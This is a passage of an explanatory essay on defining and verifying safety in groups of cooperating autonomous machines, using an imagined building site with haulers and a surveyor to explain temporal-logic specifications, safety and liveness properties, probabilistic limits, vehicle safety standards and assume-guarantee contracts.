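# Safety in groups of cooperating autonomous systems: predicting and avoiding behaviour that violates requirements, and the difficulty of specifying it

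## The definition and the terms it depends on

A group of cooperating autonomous systems is safe if its designers, its operators or the agents themselves can predict and avoid behaviour that would violate the group's requirements. Typical requirements are that the group injures nobody and does not damage its surroundings. Examples of such groups are farm vehicles that harvest a field in convoy, warehouse robots that share an aisle and software agents that divide up a job.

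The definition requires a group, some account of who or what belongs to it, requirements for the group, and possible behaviour that would violate them. Someone or something must predict that behaviour, and someone or something must prevent it. "Can" is best read as meaning that the people and machines involved reliably use these abilities, because otherwise a machine that could have braked but ran somebody over would still satisfy the definition.

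The definition combines ideas from several fields. The part about requirements comes from verification, which *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes as the process of determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. Prediction is part of safety engineering. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that engineers in the car industry identify hazards, analyse the risk of each and mitigate it until no single hazard carries an unreasonable risk. Avoidance corresponds to one of the main tasks of safeguarding in the literature review *Safeguarding autonomous systems* (2022), which is to keep a system out of critical states.

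*Training the next generation of experts*, from the Safe and Trusted AI PhD programme at King's College London and Imperial College London, gives a shorter definition, under which an AI system is safe "when we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour". Such assurance is close to prediction, since whoever has it expects in advance that the system will behave correctly. Adding avoidance to the definition allows a system to count as safe even if nobody can vouch for all its actions beforehand, provided it can stop before violating a requirement.

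### A building site beside a stream

A made-up example makes the terms easier to follow. An autonomous loader digs soil out of a bank and drops it into two autonomous haulers, which carry it along a dirt track to a tip at the far end of a building site. Part of the track runs beside a stream. One person works on the site on foot, a surveyor who checks levels and moves marker pegs. Nobody drives the machines. A manager gives them the job in the morning, and they then decide among themselves which hauler is loaded first, which one waits where the track narrows, and how fast each machine goes.

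There are two requirements: nobody is injured, and nothing pollutes the stream.

*Analysis of Autonomous Mobile Collectives in Complex Physical Environments* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and colleagues, 2020) reports on a seminar about a similar site, an imagined "Smart Farm" where lorries and harvesters form convoys in the fields. The critical events that participants discussed included a communication failure within the convoy, a farmer's car driving into its area and farm workers walking into it. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that complex environments rarely allow a complete separation of physical space, so the machines have to deal with pedestrians, animals and human-driven vehicles that they do not control and often cannot see with short-range sensors.

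### Agents and groups

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions with little or no human supervision. The hauler is one because its instructions are to get the soil to the tip, and its software chooses the speed and when to set off. A conveyor belt doing the same job would not be. Leahy and colleagues distinguish autonomy from automation by the surroundings as much as by the machine. A robot in an assembly plant may work alone and even intelligently, but they call it automated because its makers control everything it will meet and can predict all its decisions. An autonomous system makes its own decisions in a complex and unpredictable environment, and it need not be especially clever. According to Dstl's *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, these systems are valuable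 because they can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. That ability also makes it hard to be confident about what they will do.

A body is optional. Leahy and colleagues mention high-frequency trading programs as agents without one.

A collaborative group consists of several autonomous agents, sometimes with people, that act in a shared setting towards a common task. The loader and the haulers form one such group, and with the surveyor they form a larger one. Members may differ in kind and in what they see. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) describes four autonomous vehicles at a road junction with a pedestrian in it. Each vehicle has its own distance and angle to the pedestrian and forms its own true-or-false belief about whether anyone is there. By sharing these beliefs, a vehicle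 with a poor view can correct its mistake, if it has a rule for deciding which vehicles to trust when reports conflict. The paper proposes relying on the vehicles with the better view, because a majority vote does not always make the group more reliable.

The definition applies to the group as a whole because checking the members one at a time is not enough. The University of York's *2.4. Controlling interactions with other systems* warns engineers that a system that is safe by itself may take part in unsafe behaviour once it interacts with others. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes the point mathematically, with two programs that are each safe on every input but unsafe as a pair.

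### Four classes of autonomous system

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) sorts autonomous systems into four classes, according to whether a system has one agent or several and whether people interact with it. Both criteria come from earlier work.

| Class | Examples in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* | Counterpart on the building site | Within the definition? |
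|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Automated driving, drones | One hauler working alone | No |
| Several agents | Robot swarms | Loader and haulers, with the surveyor at home | Yes |
| One agent assisting a person | AI in healthcare, human-robot interaction | A single machine carrying the surveyor's pegs | No |
| Several agents collaborating with people | Emergencies, disaster relief | The whole site at work | Yes |

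The definition covers the two classes with several agents. Much of it would also make sense for a lone hauler, but the question of whose behaviour counts hardly arises there. Existing standards are of limited help with the classes the definition covers. In an earlier version of their paper, Abeywickrama and colleagues note that the ISO standards for industrial and service robots address the safety of the individual robot and do not ensure the safety of a swarm, whose behaviour emerges from interaction.

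The classes are less sharply separated than a table makes them appear. Automated driving is listed among the single agents, yet Abeywickrama and colleagues themselves call urban driving an intrinsically interactive activity, with several actors whose intentions the vehicle cannot read. The classification seems to depend on whether the people share the task. The surveyor shares it, so the site belongs in the last row, whereas a walker who climbs the fence to retrieve a dog is part of the environment. The first requirement, that *nobody* is injured, protects both of them.

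### Requirements, specifications and traces

A requirement is a statement, usually in ordinary language, of what must or must not happen in the world, such as "nothing pollutes the stream". According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.3 Defining safety requirements*, safety requirements set out what a robot or autonomous system must achieve in operation to count as sufficiently safe. Engineers derive the high-level requirements largely from their understanding of how hazards may arise, and later refine them into more detailed ones.

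Leahy and colleagues show why the refinement is necessary. Suppose a driverless car must have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. Nobody can check this directly before release, because collecting enough data would mean running unverified cars on the road for a very long time. With a conventional system, engineers work out how reliable the sensors, actuators and control system must each be for the whole system to meet the target, then check those reliabilities.

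A formal specification is a requirement written in a mathematical language, so that one can check a given behaviour against it. For a hauler and the surveyor it might be

□ (*v* > 0 → *d* ≥ 5)

where *v* is the hauler's speed in metres per second, *d* is its distance from her in metres and the box means "at every moment". In words: whenever the hauler is moving, it is at least five metres away from her. The box belongs to temporal logic, a family of notations for statements about how things unfold over time. Which logic to pick is a real decision. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) raises the case of an engineer who wants to judge whether a system's actions were justified, as one would with a human being, and who may then need a logic that can express what the system believed.

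Distance rules like this one are in use. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse, set up for a robotics competition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which a robot hangs from a gantry above the floor. Researchers took constraints from the standards for collaborative robots and used a runtime monitor, a program that watches a system as it runs, to check the separation between the robot and a human operator. Farrell and colleagues also note that many specifications pair an assumption with a guarantee. The hauler's guarantee of five metres, for example, might hold only on the assumption that the surveyor never moves faster than a walk. It is harder to say whether the five-metre rule captures "nobody is injured", or to turn such requirements into formulas in general.

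A trace is the sequence of states that a system passes through in one run. Suppose a hauler rolls towards the surveyor, brakes late and stops. Its distance from her, measured every second, is 12, 9, 6 and then 4 metres, and it is still moving at the fourth reading. That trace violates the specification at the fourth state, whatever happens afterwards. For a group, each state has to include every member: where the loader's bucket is, how fast both haulers are going, where the surveyor stands, and what is in the water. The log of a single hauler therefore contains only part of the trace.

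Gleirscher and colleagues describe the job of a specification in similar terms. It labels some observable behaviours of a collective as desirable, some as undesirable and others as somewhere in between, and the more complete and precise it is, the better it separates them. (Formal verification also has the term "safety property", for a property whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. That is a narrower notion than safety in the definition.)

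### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm when combined with some condition in its surroundings. A hauler reversing with mud on its rear camera is in a hazardous state, and a person behind it is the condition that turns the hazard into an accident. A hauler with a cracked fuel line is in a hazardous state when it is along the stream, and rain may be the condition that leads to harm.

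The road-vehicle standards that Koopman and Widen compare define a hazard more loosely, as a potential source of harm, but they differ on its cause. ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which leaves out a vehicle that is dangerous even when it does exactly what its designers intended. ISO 21448 fills part of that gap by covering hazards caused by incomplete specifications and by the technical limits of equipment such as sensors. Much of the trouble on a building site would come from these two sources.

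Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance per year that a hauler crushes the surveyor's foot is a serious risk, whereas a one-in-ten chance that it flattens a marker peg is a slight one. The standards also differ on what counts as harm, which matters for the second requirement. In ISO 26262, harm means physical injury to people, so diesel in the stream would not count. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, replaces harm with "loss", which also covers property, animals and the environment.

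### Two collisions

Either prediction or avoidance can occur without the other, though the two are easy to confuse because the point of foreseeing an accident is to prevent it.

Suppose a loaded hauler is travelling along the track at 8 metres per second. Its software takes half a second to register a person and start braking, and the hauler covers 4 metres in that time. It then slows by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs another 8² / (2 × 2) = 16 metres to stop, or 20 metres in all. The surveyor steps out from behind a heap of soil 12 metres ahead. The software correctly predicts a collision, but too late to prevent it. After 4 metres of reaction and 8 of braking, the hauler is still moving at about 5.7 metres per second, and it can't swerve because the heap is on one side and the stream is on the other. At 5 metres per second it would have stopped in under 9 metres, but someone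 had to choose that speed before she came into view.

In the other case, a hauler reverses at 1 metre per second, slowly enough to stop within a metre. The surveyor is kneeling behind it to read a peg. The software that detects people was trained on pictures of people standing, and the engineers who tested the machine had not considered a person kneeling. The software labels her a low mound of soil, which the hauler is allowed to drive over. For ten seconds a single braking command would prevent the accident, but none comes.

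An accident that Koopman and Widen recount has elements of both. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard and struck her anyway. They allow that more defensive driving might have avoided that impact, but by the time the robotaxi was braking it was too late. The robotaxi then stopped, and staying where it was would have prevented what followed. Instead it lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. The company tried to present this as a freak event that could not have been foreseen. Koopman and Widen disagree, because a vehicle that has just struck somebody should not move before it has established where that person is. The second injury could have been foreseeable even though nobody had foreseen it, and the definition depends on what people and machines *can* predict.

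A runtime monitor can give a timely warning, but it cannot by itself determine how the system should respond. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects that a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should. The vehicle could brake earlier from then on, restrict itself to less hazardous conditions or stop.

Avoidance does not require forecasts of particular accidents. If all three machines stop whenever the surveyor is on the site, no hauler will run her over, and no software has to work out where she is heading. Somebody only had to realise beforehand that moving machines and a person on foot could meet. *FormIDEAble* (2026) takes a more refined approach at the design stage, for autonomous agents that cooperate with people. Its safety requirements concern which states the system can reach, and an algorithm builds a strategy for the agents that meets those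 requirements by construction and otherwise performs as well as possible. The algorithm needs a formal model of how the people will behave, so the safety guarantee does not cover a surveyor who does something the model leaves out.

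## Violation of a requirement, and how it differs from harm and risk

A hauler that is still moving four metres from the surveyor breaks the five-metre rule, even if it then stops and she is unhurt. If she twists her ankle while hurrying away from a hauler that never comes within six metres of her, there is an injury but no breach. A hauler that reverses all afternoon with mud on its rear camera poses a risk the whole time, even if nobody is behind it and there is no breach or injury. Researchers in formal verification define safety in terms of violations, while the main safety standards for road vehicles define it in terms of risk, so the same machines can be safe under one definition and unsafe under the other.

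### Properties as sets of traces

In formal verification, a property is a set of traces, or runs. The property "no moving machine touches the surveyor" is the set of all conceivable runs of the building site in which no such contact occurs, and a violation is a run outside that set. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A program has a property if the set contains every run the program can produce. A group therefore fails a requirement if it can produce even one run outside the set, however unlikely that run is and however slight its consequences.

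In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided properties into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport later traced the pair to Robert Floyd's 1967 work on single-process programs that stop. Floyd had proved separately that such a program gives a correct result if it stops, and that it does stop. Programs with several processes running at once often need not stop, so Lamport needed more general notions.

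In one of Lamport's examples, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for *b* messages, and another takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages never falls below zero or rises above *b*. Lamport proved it by finding conditions that hold at the start and that no single step of either process can make false. Such a proof cannot show that anything ever gets done, because a program that does nothing also keeps its conditions true. For liveness, Alpern and Schneider point to a different kind of argument, in which each step reduces some quantity that cannot keep falling forever. For instance, a hauler that gets at least ten metres closer to the tip every minute must eventually arrive.

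### When a violation is final

Alpern and Schneider gave both notions exact definitions. Write *P* for a property, σ for a whole trace, σᵢ for the first *i* states of that trace and β for any infinite continuation. *P* is a safety property if, for every trace σ,

σ ∉ *P* → ∃*i* ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ *P*

The sign ∉ means "is not in", the arrow means "if … then", ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The formula therefore means that if a trace violates the property, then it has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates the property. Anything can count as the bad event, as long as there is an identifiable point at which it has happened.

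For liveness, write α for any finite beginning. *P* is a liveness property if

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ *P*

Whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still satisfy the property. In a footnote the paper quotes Cicero: "While there's life there's hope."

Both definitions are about logic and ignore how serious an event is. A hauler that creeps past the surveyor at a distance of 4.9 metres has broken the five-metre rule for good, though she may not have noticed. Similarly, a liveness property can still be satisfiable in theory when it no longer is in practice. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) treats any infinite sequence of states as a behaviour, whether or not the program could produce it. If a hauler rolls into the stream and floods its engine, "the load eventually arrives" is still unbroken, because the mathematics allows a next state in which the load is at the tip. Somebody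 who knows that the engine is dead can conclude that the load will stay where it is, but that conclusion depends on knowledge of the machine.

Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definitions were right, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts.

### The building site's rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic uses the box □ for "at every moment", the diamond ◇ for "now or at some later moment", and the sign ¬ for "not". Let *c* stand for "a moving machine is touching the surveyor" and *a* for "the load is at the tip". "No contact with the person" then becomes □ ¬*c*, which means that at every moment, no moving machine is touching her. "The load is eventually delivered" becomes ◇ *a*.

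The formula □ ¬*c* expresses a safety property, since any run that violates it has a first moment of contact, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The formula ◇ *a* expresses a liveness property. The load could still arrive after any finite delay, so no finite log can show a violation.

A small change in wording can move a rule from one class to the other. In the table below, *l* means "a load leaves the bank", *t* is the number of minutes since the load left, *w* means "the hauler is waiting" and *g* means "the loader has signalled that its bucket is clear".

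| Rule | Formula | Class | When a log can show a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moving machine touches the surveyor | □ ¬*c* | Safety | At the moment of contact |
| The load eventually arrives | ◇ *a* | Liveness | Never |
| Whenever a load leaves, a load later arrives | □ (*l* → ◇ *a*) | Liveness | Never |
| The load arrives within thirty minutes | □ (*t* > 30 → *a*) | Safety | As soon as thirty minutes have passed |
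| The hauler waits until the loader signals, and the signal comes | *w* U *g* | Neither | Only if the hauler sets off too early |

The U in the last row stands for "until". It combines a safety property, that the hauler does not set off before the signal, with a liveness property, that the signal eventually comes.

A site manager would surely prefer the thirty-minute rule to a promise that the load will arrive some day. Lamport concedes that liveness is useless in theory, because a program that eventually finishes might take a billion years. In practice, proving that a program finishes at all is often much easier than proving that it finishes within a given time, and a program that never finishes misses any deadline. Working out why it must finish also gives the engineer some idea of how long it will take.

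### Every property has a safety part and a liveness part

The *until* rule is an instance of Alpern and Schneider's theorem that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, the mathematics of closeness and limits, but the argument can also be explained in plain terms.

Let *P* be any property, and let *S* be the set of traces whose every finite beginning can be continued into a trace in *P*. *S* is a safety property, because any trace outside *S* has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a trace in *P*, and no continuation of that beginning can be in *S*. Now let *L* contain every trace in *P* and every trace outside *S*. The only traces in both *S* and *L* are those in *P*. *L* is a liveness property, because every finite beginning can be continued into a trace in *L*. If a beginning can be continued into a trace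 in *P*, that trace is also in *L*. If it cannot, all its continuations are outside *S* and therefore in *L*.

Suppose *P* is "no moving machine touches the surveyor, and the load arrives". Then *S* is □ ¬*c*, the rule that contact never occurs, and *L* is "the load arrives or a contact occurs". This *L* sounds odd but is harmless, because *S* already excludes every run with a contact. An engineer would instead write *L* as ◇ *a*, "the load arrives", which has the same intersection with *S*.

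The theorem matters for catching violations as they happen, because a runtime monitor sees only a finite beginning of a trace. It can report that the group has broken a requirement once the safety part is broken, but not before. Alpern and Schneider also proved that, if a system has at least two states, every property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties. Even □ ¬*c* is therefore equivalent to a pair of rules, and no log could be enough to establish that either was broken. The split into safety and liveness is useful because each part has its own method of proof and because it identifies which violations an observer can detect.

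### Machines that never move

Suppose all three machines stand by the gate all day with their engines off and nothing leaking. No moving machine touches the surveyor, no hauler moves within five metres of her, and nothing pollutes the stream. The group has satisfied every "never" rule so far, so it is safe by the definition, even though it has not moved any soil from the bank.

Lamport points out that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. He warns that a mistake in writing down a program may rule out the runs in which the program would go wrong. For example, if a misplaced symbol in the model of the site keeps the haulers' speed at zero, a model checker (a program that searches possible runs for violations) will find no collisions. Checking that the load eventually arrives would expose the mistake.

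Motionless machines can reasonably be called safe, just as a building site is safer when it is shut on Sunday than when work is under way. Their lack of progress is a separate problem. A more serious one is that standing still can itself endanger people. Koopman and Widen report that emergency responders in San Francisco described at least 55 occasions on which robotaxis had interfered with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Often the vehicle had immobilised itself to avoid a crash. None of these incidents definitively led to harm, but they delayed and distracted the responders. In another case, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and a line of robotaxis stopped on streets unconnected with the concert.

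On the building site, a hauler that stops on the narrow stretch of track would block an ambulance. "Whenever an ambulance is at the gate, the track is clear within two minutes" is a safety property in the formal sense, and a group can violate it by standing still. Machines that do nothing meet every requirement in this example only because the list is so short.

### A limit on the probability of an accident

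"There is at most one chance in a thousand that a moving machine touches the surveyor this year" is a limit on all the runs that could have happened and how likely each of them was, so no single trace can satisfy or violate it. The year's trace records only whether a contact happened. A contact could have happened even if the chance was one in a million, or not happened even if the chance was one in two.

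Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014), in *Probably Safe or Live*, show how to extend the theory to such cases. They replace the single trace with a tree. Each branching point is a state, and each branch leads to a possible next state and carries its probability. A property is then a set of trees. In the notation they use, the rule reads

[◇ *c*]≤0.001

where *c* now covers only contacts during the coming year. In words: the total probability of the branches that reach a contact is at most 0.001.

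A rule of this form is a safety property of the tree. If the true probability is above 0.001, some finite part of the tree already contains contacts whose probabilities add up to more than 0.001, and the sum cannot fall however the rest of the tree grows. Katoen and colleagues prove that if "at most" becomes "less than", such rules are in general neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, machines that run without a time limit might become more careful with every trip. The chance that the first contact happens on trip 1 is 0.0005, on trip 2 it is 0.00025, and it keeps halving. The total over all trips is exactly 0.001, so the machines violate the rule "less than 0.001". After any finite number of trips, however, the sum is still below 0.001, so nobody can find the violation by examining a finite part of the tree.

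No manufacturer will care about the difference between 0.001 and slightly less. In practice, it matters more who can see a violation of the "at most" rule. Seeing one takes the whole tree, which is a model of the site with all its probabilities, so a person standing beside the track can't see it because they observe only one branch.

### Requirements that compare several runs

Other requirements can only be checked by comparing traces, even though they contain no probabilities. Suppose the haulers must brake equally early for everybody, whatever they are wearing. In one run, the surveyor wears a grey jacket and the hauler starts braking 14 metres away from her. In another run, everything is the same except that her jacket is yellow, and the hauler starts braking at 11 metres. Each run is acceptable by itself because the hauler stops in good time, but together they violate the requirement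 because the braking distances differ.

Koopman and Widen point out that software trained on data with too few people in yellow clothing may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called such requirements hyperproperties. A property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of traces, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all the system's possible behaviour taken together. The standard example, from computer security, is that an outsider should be unable to infer a secret from what a program does in public. Testing this requires comparing runs that differ only in the secret. The distinction between safety and liveness carries over to hyperproperties, as does the decomposition theorem. Violations of the rule about jackets are comparatively easy to prove, because two finite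 runs side by side are enough. But no two mornings on the real site differ only in a jacket, so somebody has to stage the comparison on a test track or in a simulator.

### Safety as the absence of unreasonable risk

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The companion standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) keeps both definitions and applies them to vehicles that depend on sensors and complex algorithms to understand their surroundings. Under these definitions, a vehicle can be safe and still injure somebody, if the chance of the injury was low enough given its severity.

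To make this usable, engineers set an acceptance criterion. ISO gives the example of using traffic statistics to derive a reasonable level of risk, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres. Engineers then choose a validation target as evidence that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as a set number of hours in an endurance run without hazardous behaviour. A contractor could do the same for the haulers, using accident records from comparable sites to set the criterion and a few hundred hours of trial runs as the validation target.

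The standards differ over who decides what is acceptable. Many of them rely on a safety case, which *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The definitions in the table come from Koopman and Widen's comparison.

| Standard | What safety means | What settles whether a risk is acceptable |
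|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Absence of unreasonable risk | Society's moral concepts |
| UL 4600 (autonomous vehicles) | Acceptable risk for the vehicle as a whole, after mitigation | The safety case, whose authors say what "safe" means |
| MIL-STD-882E (US military) | Freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, with acceptable risk as the working goal | A designated authority |
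| Def Stan 00-56 (British military) | Freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm | Whether a further reduction is reasonably practicable |

The British criterion can be stricter than the one in ISO 26262, since it requires further reductions even where a risk is already reasonable. Koopman and Widen think it may also be too lax for new technology, because there may be no practicable way to reduce the risk to a level the people affected would accept.

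### Why driverless vehicles strain these definitions

Koopman and Widen argue that definitions based on risk need revision once there is no driver. Drivers have always done a lot of safety work that no standard had to describe, such as noticing when conditions are too bad to continue, making room for a fire engine and obeying the law. ISO 26262 also relies on drivers when it grades each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well somebody could control the situation. In a vehicle without a crew, it is unclear who would have that control.

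Part of their criticism is that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require engineers to work out the risk of the whole vehicle. Suppose that engineers find 40 hazards on the building site, each with a one in 10,000 chance per year of seriously injuring somebody, and judge each chance to be reasonable. Together the hazards amount to roughly a one in 250 chance per year, but nobody has judged whether that total is reasonable. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks.

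Some hazards will be missing from the list. Public roads may hold a very large number of dangers, each too rare for any test programme to encounter before release. ISO 21448 allows for improvement after release, but it still presumes that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk on the first day. Koopman and Widen doubt this. They also object to limiting the claim of safety to a defined set of conditions, since a driverless vehicle has to recognise for itself when it has left those conditions and respond sensibly, for example when a cloudburst arrives despite a sunny forecast.

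Koopman and Widen also object that lower net risk may not be enough for people to consider a technology safe, even if engineers knew every probability exactly. A technology might halve the number of road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. With invented figures, 100 deaths a year, including 20 pedestrians, would become 50, including 40 pedestrians. Many people would refuse to call that safe, although the net risk is much lower. Similarly, a vehicle might roll slowly through stop signs whenever it judges the junction to be clear. Even if a study showed that this prevents rear-end collisions, Koopman and Widen expect that people would still see an unreasonable risk in a machine designed to break traffic law. One manufacturer had to recall a driving system that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

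They therefore propose to define safety as the satisfaction of a set of safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders impose on risk or on some other aspect of the system. The absence of unreasonable risk would normally be one of these constraints. Others could limit the risk to particular groups of people or forbid certain behaviour outright, for example by requiring the vehicle to pull out of the traffic lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, regardless of how likely its software estimates a collision to be. They also widen "risk" to include patterns of losses, because minor incidents concentrated in one poor neighbourhood may matter more together than they do individually.

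Koopman and Widen acknowledge that constraints of this kind may reduce a system's net benefit and possibly even its net safety. Rejecting the technology in the example because of the pedestrians would leave 50 lives a year unsaved. Defending that choice requires the moral position that it matters who bears a risk as well as how large the risk is. This position is common, but a better definition of safety cannot establish it.

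### Meeting the specification and still causing an accident

An account of safety in terms of violations misses some accidents. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that a system can do exactly what its specification demands, with every part working, and still hurt somebody because the specification permitted a dangerous situation. ISO 21448, which lists her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) in its bibliography, calls one form of this problem "insufficiency of specification". In one of the standard's examples, the specification for an adaptive cruise control is incomplete on the distance to the vehicle in front, so the car follows too closely.

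The five-metre rule for the hauler, □ (*v* > 0 → *d* ≥ 5), would fail in this way if an engineer copied it unchanged to the loader, where *v* would be the speed of the tracks over the ground. The loader stands still while it digs, so *v* is zero and the formula is true whatever the distance. If the surveyor walked up to check a level, the arm could swing round and knock her down while all three machines satisfied their formulas throughout the run. A proof of correctness would still be valid, but it would cover only the movement of the loader's tracks and not the movement of its arm.

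Better perception does not remove the difficulty either. McDermid and colleagues describe a safety process that includes searching for decisions that would be undesirable even if the system perceived its surroundings perfectly. They also regard autonomous systems as characteristically having objectives that people can define only partially or implicitly. A human driving from York to London fills in the missing details, whereas a machine can rely only on what its designers wrote down and what it has learned from data.

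### A clear verdict or a matter of degree

The concept of violation is useful mainly because people can check for it. Two engineers who check the same log against the same formula will get the same answer, even if they distrust each other. They don't have to judge what society tolerates or estimate how likely the run was. But the answer is only as useful as the formula, and in the case of the loader it would have been worthless. The formal theory doesn't distinguish good requirements from bad ones, because any set of traces is a property.

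A yes or no also treats all violations alike. A hauler that creeps past at 4.9 metres gets the same verdict as one that races past at half a metre. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) addresses this without using probabilities, by letting a property give each trace a value instead of a yes or no. The decomposition theorem still holds: the value of any property on a trace is the smaller of the values given by a safety property and a liveness property. In the paper's example about response times, the safety part checks whether the longest response stays within a permitted bound, and the liveness part tracks the average. For the hauler, the value could be the smallest distance from the surveyor at which it was moving, so that 4.9 metres counts as a minor violation and 0.5 metres as a serious one.

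Such values grade what happened in a run but not how likely the run was, so a measure of risk is also needed. It is needed mainly because no group of heavy machines working beside a person can satisfy □ ¬*c* in all possible runs. For example, a brake hose can burst on a slope. If safety required every conceivable run to be free of contact, only an idle site would be safe, and the definition could not be used to distinguish a careful contractor from a reckless one, as risk can. Risk also helps engineers decide what to fix first.

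But judging safety by risk requires two things that are hard to obtain. The first is probabilities, including those of events that have never happened, and estimating them is a subject in itself. The second is a judgement about which risks are acceptable. An engineer cannot derive a number from "valid societal moral concepts", and in practice the engineer's employer often supplies one. Even after a hauler has struck somebody, its manufacturer can maintain that the risk was reasonable and that this was the rare case, and nobody can refute that from the log of the run.

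Rolling through a stop sign was a deliberate decision by the software, whereas a burst hose is a mechanical failure. It makes sense to hold the software's decisions to absolute rules, such as that it never *plans* a path within five metres of the surveyor in any run. An engineer can check such a rule without knowing any probabilities. What happens on the track also depends on mud, hoses and the surveyor, so a limit on probability is a more realistic requirement there.

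### A requirement with a probability in it

The formula [◇ *c*]≤0.001 combines the two accounts by limiting the probability of a violation in the formal sense, the contact *c*. The verdict is again yes or no, but it applies to the machines and their surroundings as a whole. Such a limit is also a safety constraint in Koopman and Widen's sense, since their examples of constraints include limits on individual risks and on net risk.

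The limit determines how reliable each trip must be. Suppose the haulers make 100 trips a day on 250 days a year, or 25,000 trips a year. To keep the yearly chance of a contact at one in a thousand, the chance per trip must be no more than about 0.001 / 25,000, or one in 25 million. A contractor who accepts one in a million per trip accepts a yearly chance of about 2.5 per cent, 25 times the limit. The requirement must specify a period because, if the chance per trip stayed the same and the haulers ran for ever, a contact would eventually be practically certain, and they would violate any limit below 1.

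Requirements can account for severity by setting a separate limit on the probability of each outcome. The contractor might allow one chance in ten per year that a moving hauler comes within five metres of the surveyor, one in a thousand that it touches her and one in 100,000 that it kills her. The contractor then doesn't have to decide how many near misses equal one death, as it would with a single figure for total risk.

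Somebody still has to choose the probabilities and define the events they apply to. With a limit of one in a thousand per site, a company with 500 sites should expect a contact about every other year, much more often than a company with one site. If 20 people work on foot instead of one, the limit might apply to each person or to all of them together. A shared limit allows all the risk to fall on one person, perhaps the one who works at dusk, unless a further requirement compares the runs in which different people are exposed.

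It is also hard to establish from evidence that a group has violated a probability limit. The verdict comes from a tree of possible runs, which is generated by a model that somebody built using estimated probabilities. If a hauler strikes the surveyor, her colleagues cannot tell from that one run whether the group exceeded its limit or kept to it and was unlucky. In either case, the accident violates the plain requirement that nobody is injured.

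## When every agent keeps its rules and the group does not

A group of machines can injure someone even when each machine meets its own specification, because one machine's rule may depend on a condition that another machine makes false.

### Two haulers in a narrow lane

On the building site, the track narrows to a lane 60 metres long between the stream and a retaining wall. The haulers would lose a lot of time if they had to wait outside whenever the surveyor was in the lane, so the engineers give them a more permissive rule there. A hauler must never reach a person if the lane behind her, on the side away from the hauler, is clear. The surveyor can walk out of a clear lane at 1.5 metres per second, so the engineers program the haulers to drive through at 1 metre per second.

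They test each hauler separately. The surveyor stands in the middle of the lane, the hauler enters, and she walks away from it. She is out of the lane after 20 seconds, with the hauler still 40 metres behind her. They run the test a hundred times with each machine, and it goes equally well every time.

One afternoon a loaded hauler enters the lane from the loader's end as the empty one enters from the tip's end, with the surveyor between them. The gap between the haulers shrinks by 2 metres per second and closes after 30 seconds, whichever way she walks.

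Write *E*₁ for "the lane behind her, as seen from the loaded hauler, is clear" and *M*₁ for "the loaded hauler never reaches her". *E*₂ and *M*₂ are the same statements about the empty hauler. The two rules are

*E*₁ → *M*₁ and *E*₂ → *M*₂

In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. From the loaded hauler's position, the empty one is in the lane behind her, so *E*₁ is false. *E*₂ is false for the same reason. Both rules therefore hold, even if both machines hit her. An investigator who compared each hauler's behaviour with its specification would find no violation, although the group has violated the requirement that nobody is injured.

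Requiring a hauler to stop if the lane behind the person is not clear would help in this lane, but engineers can't remove every dependence of this kind. For example, a hauler that follows another closely is safe only if the one ahead doesn't brake too sharply. A machine designed without any assumptions about the others would have to keep away from every place they could reach.

### Contracts and the condition for combining them

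Assume-guarantee reasoning makes such dependences explicit. Engineers give each agent a contract with an assumption *E* about its environment, which includes the other agents, and a guarantee *M* about its own behaviour. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, point out that no component behaves as intended if its environment is hostile enough. A circuit designed for inputs of 0 and 1 may produce nonsense if a wire's voltage is halfway between them, so its specification has to exclude such inputs.

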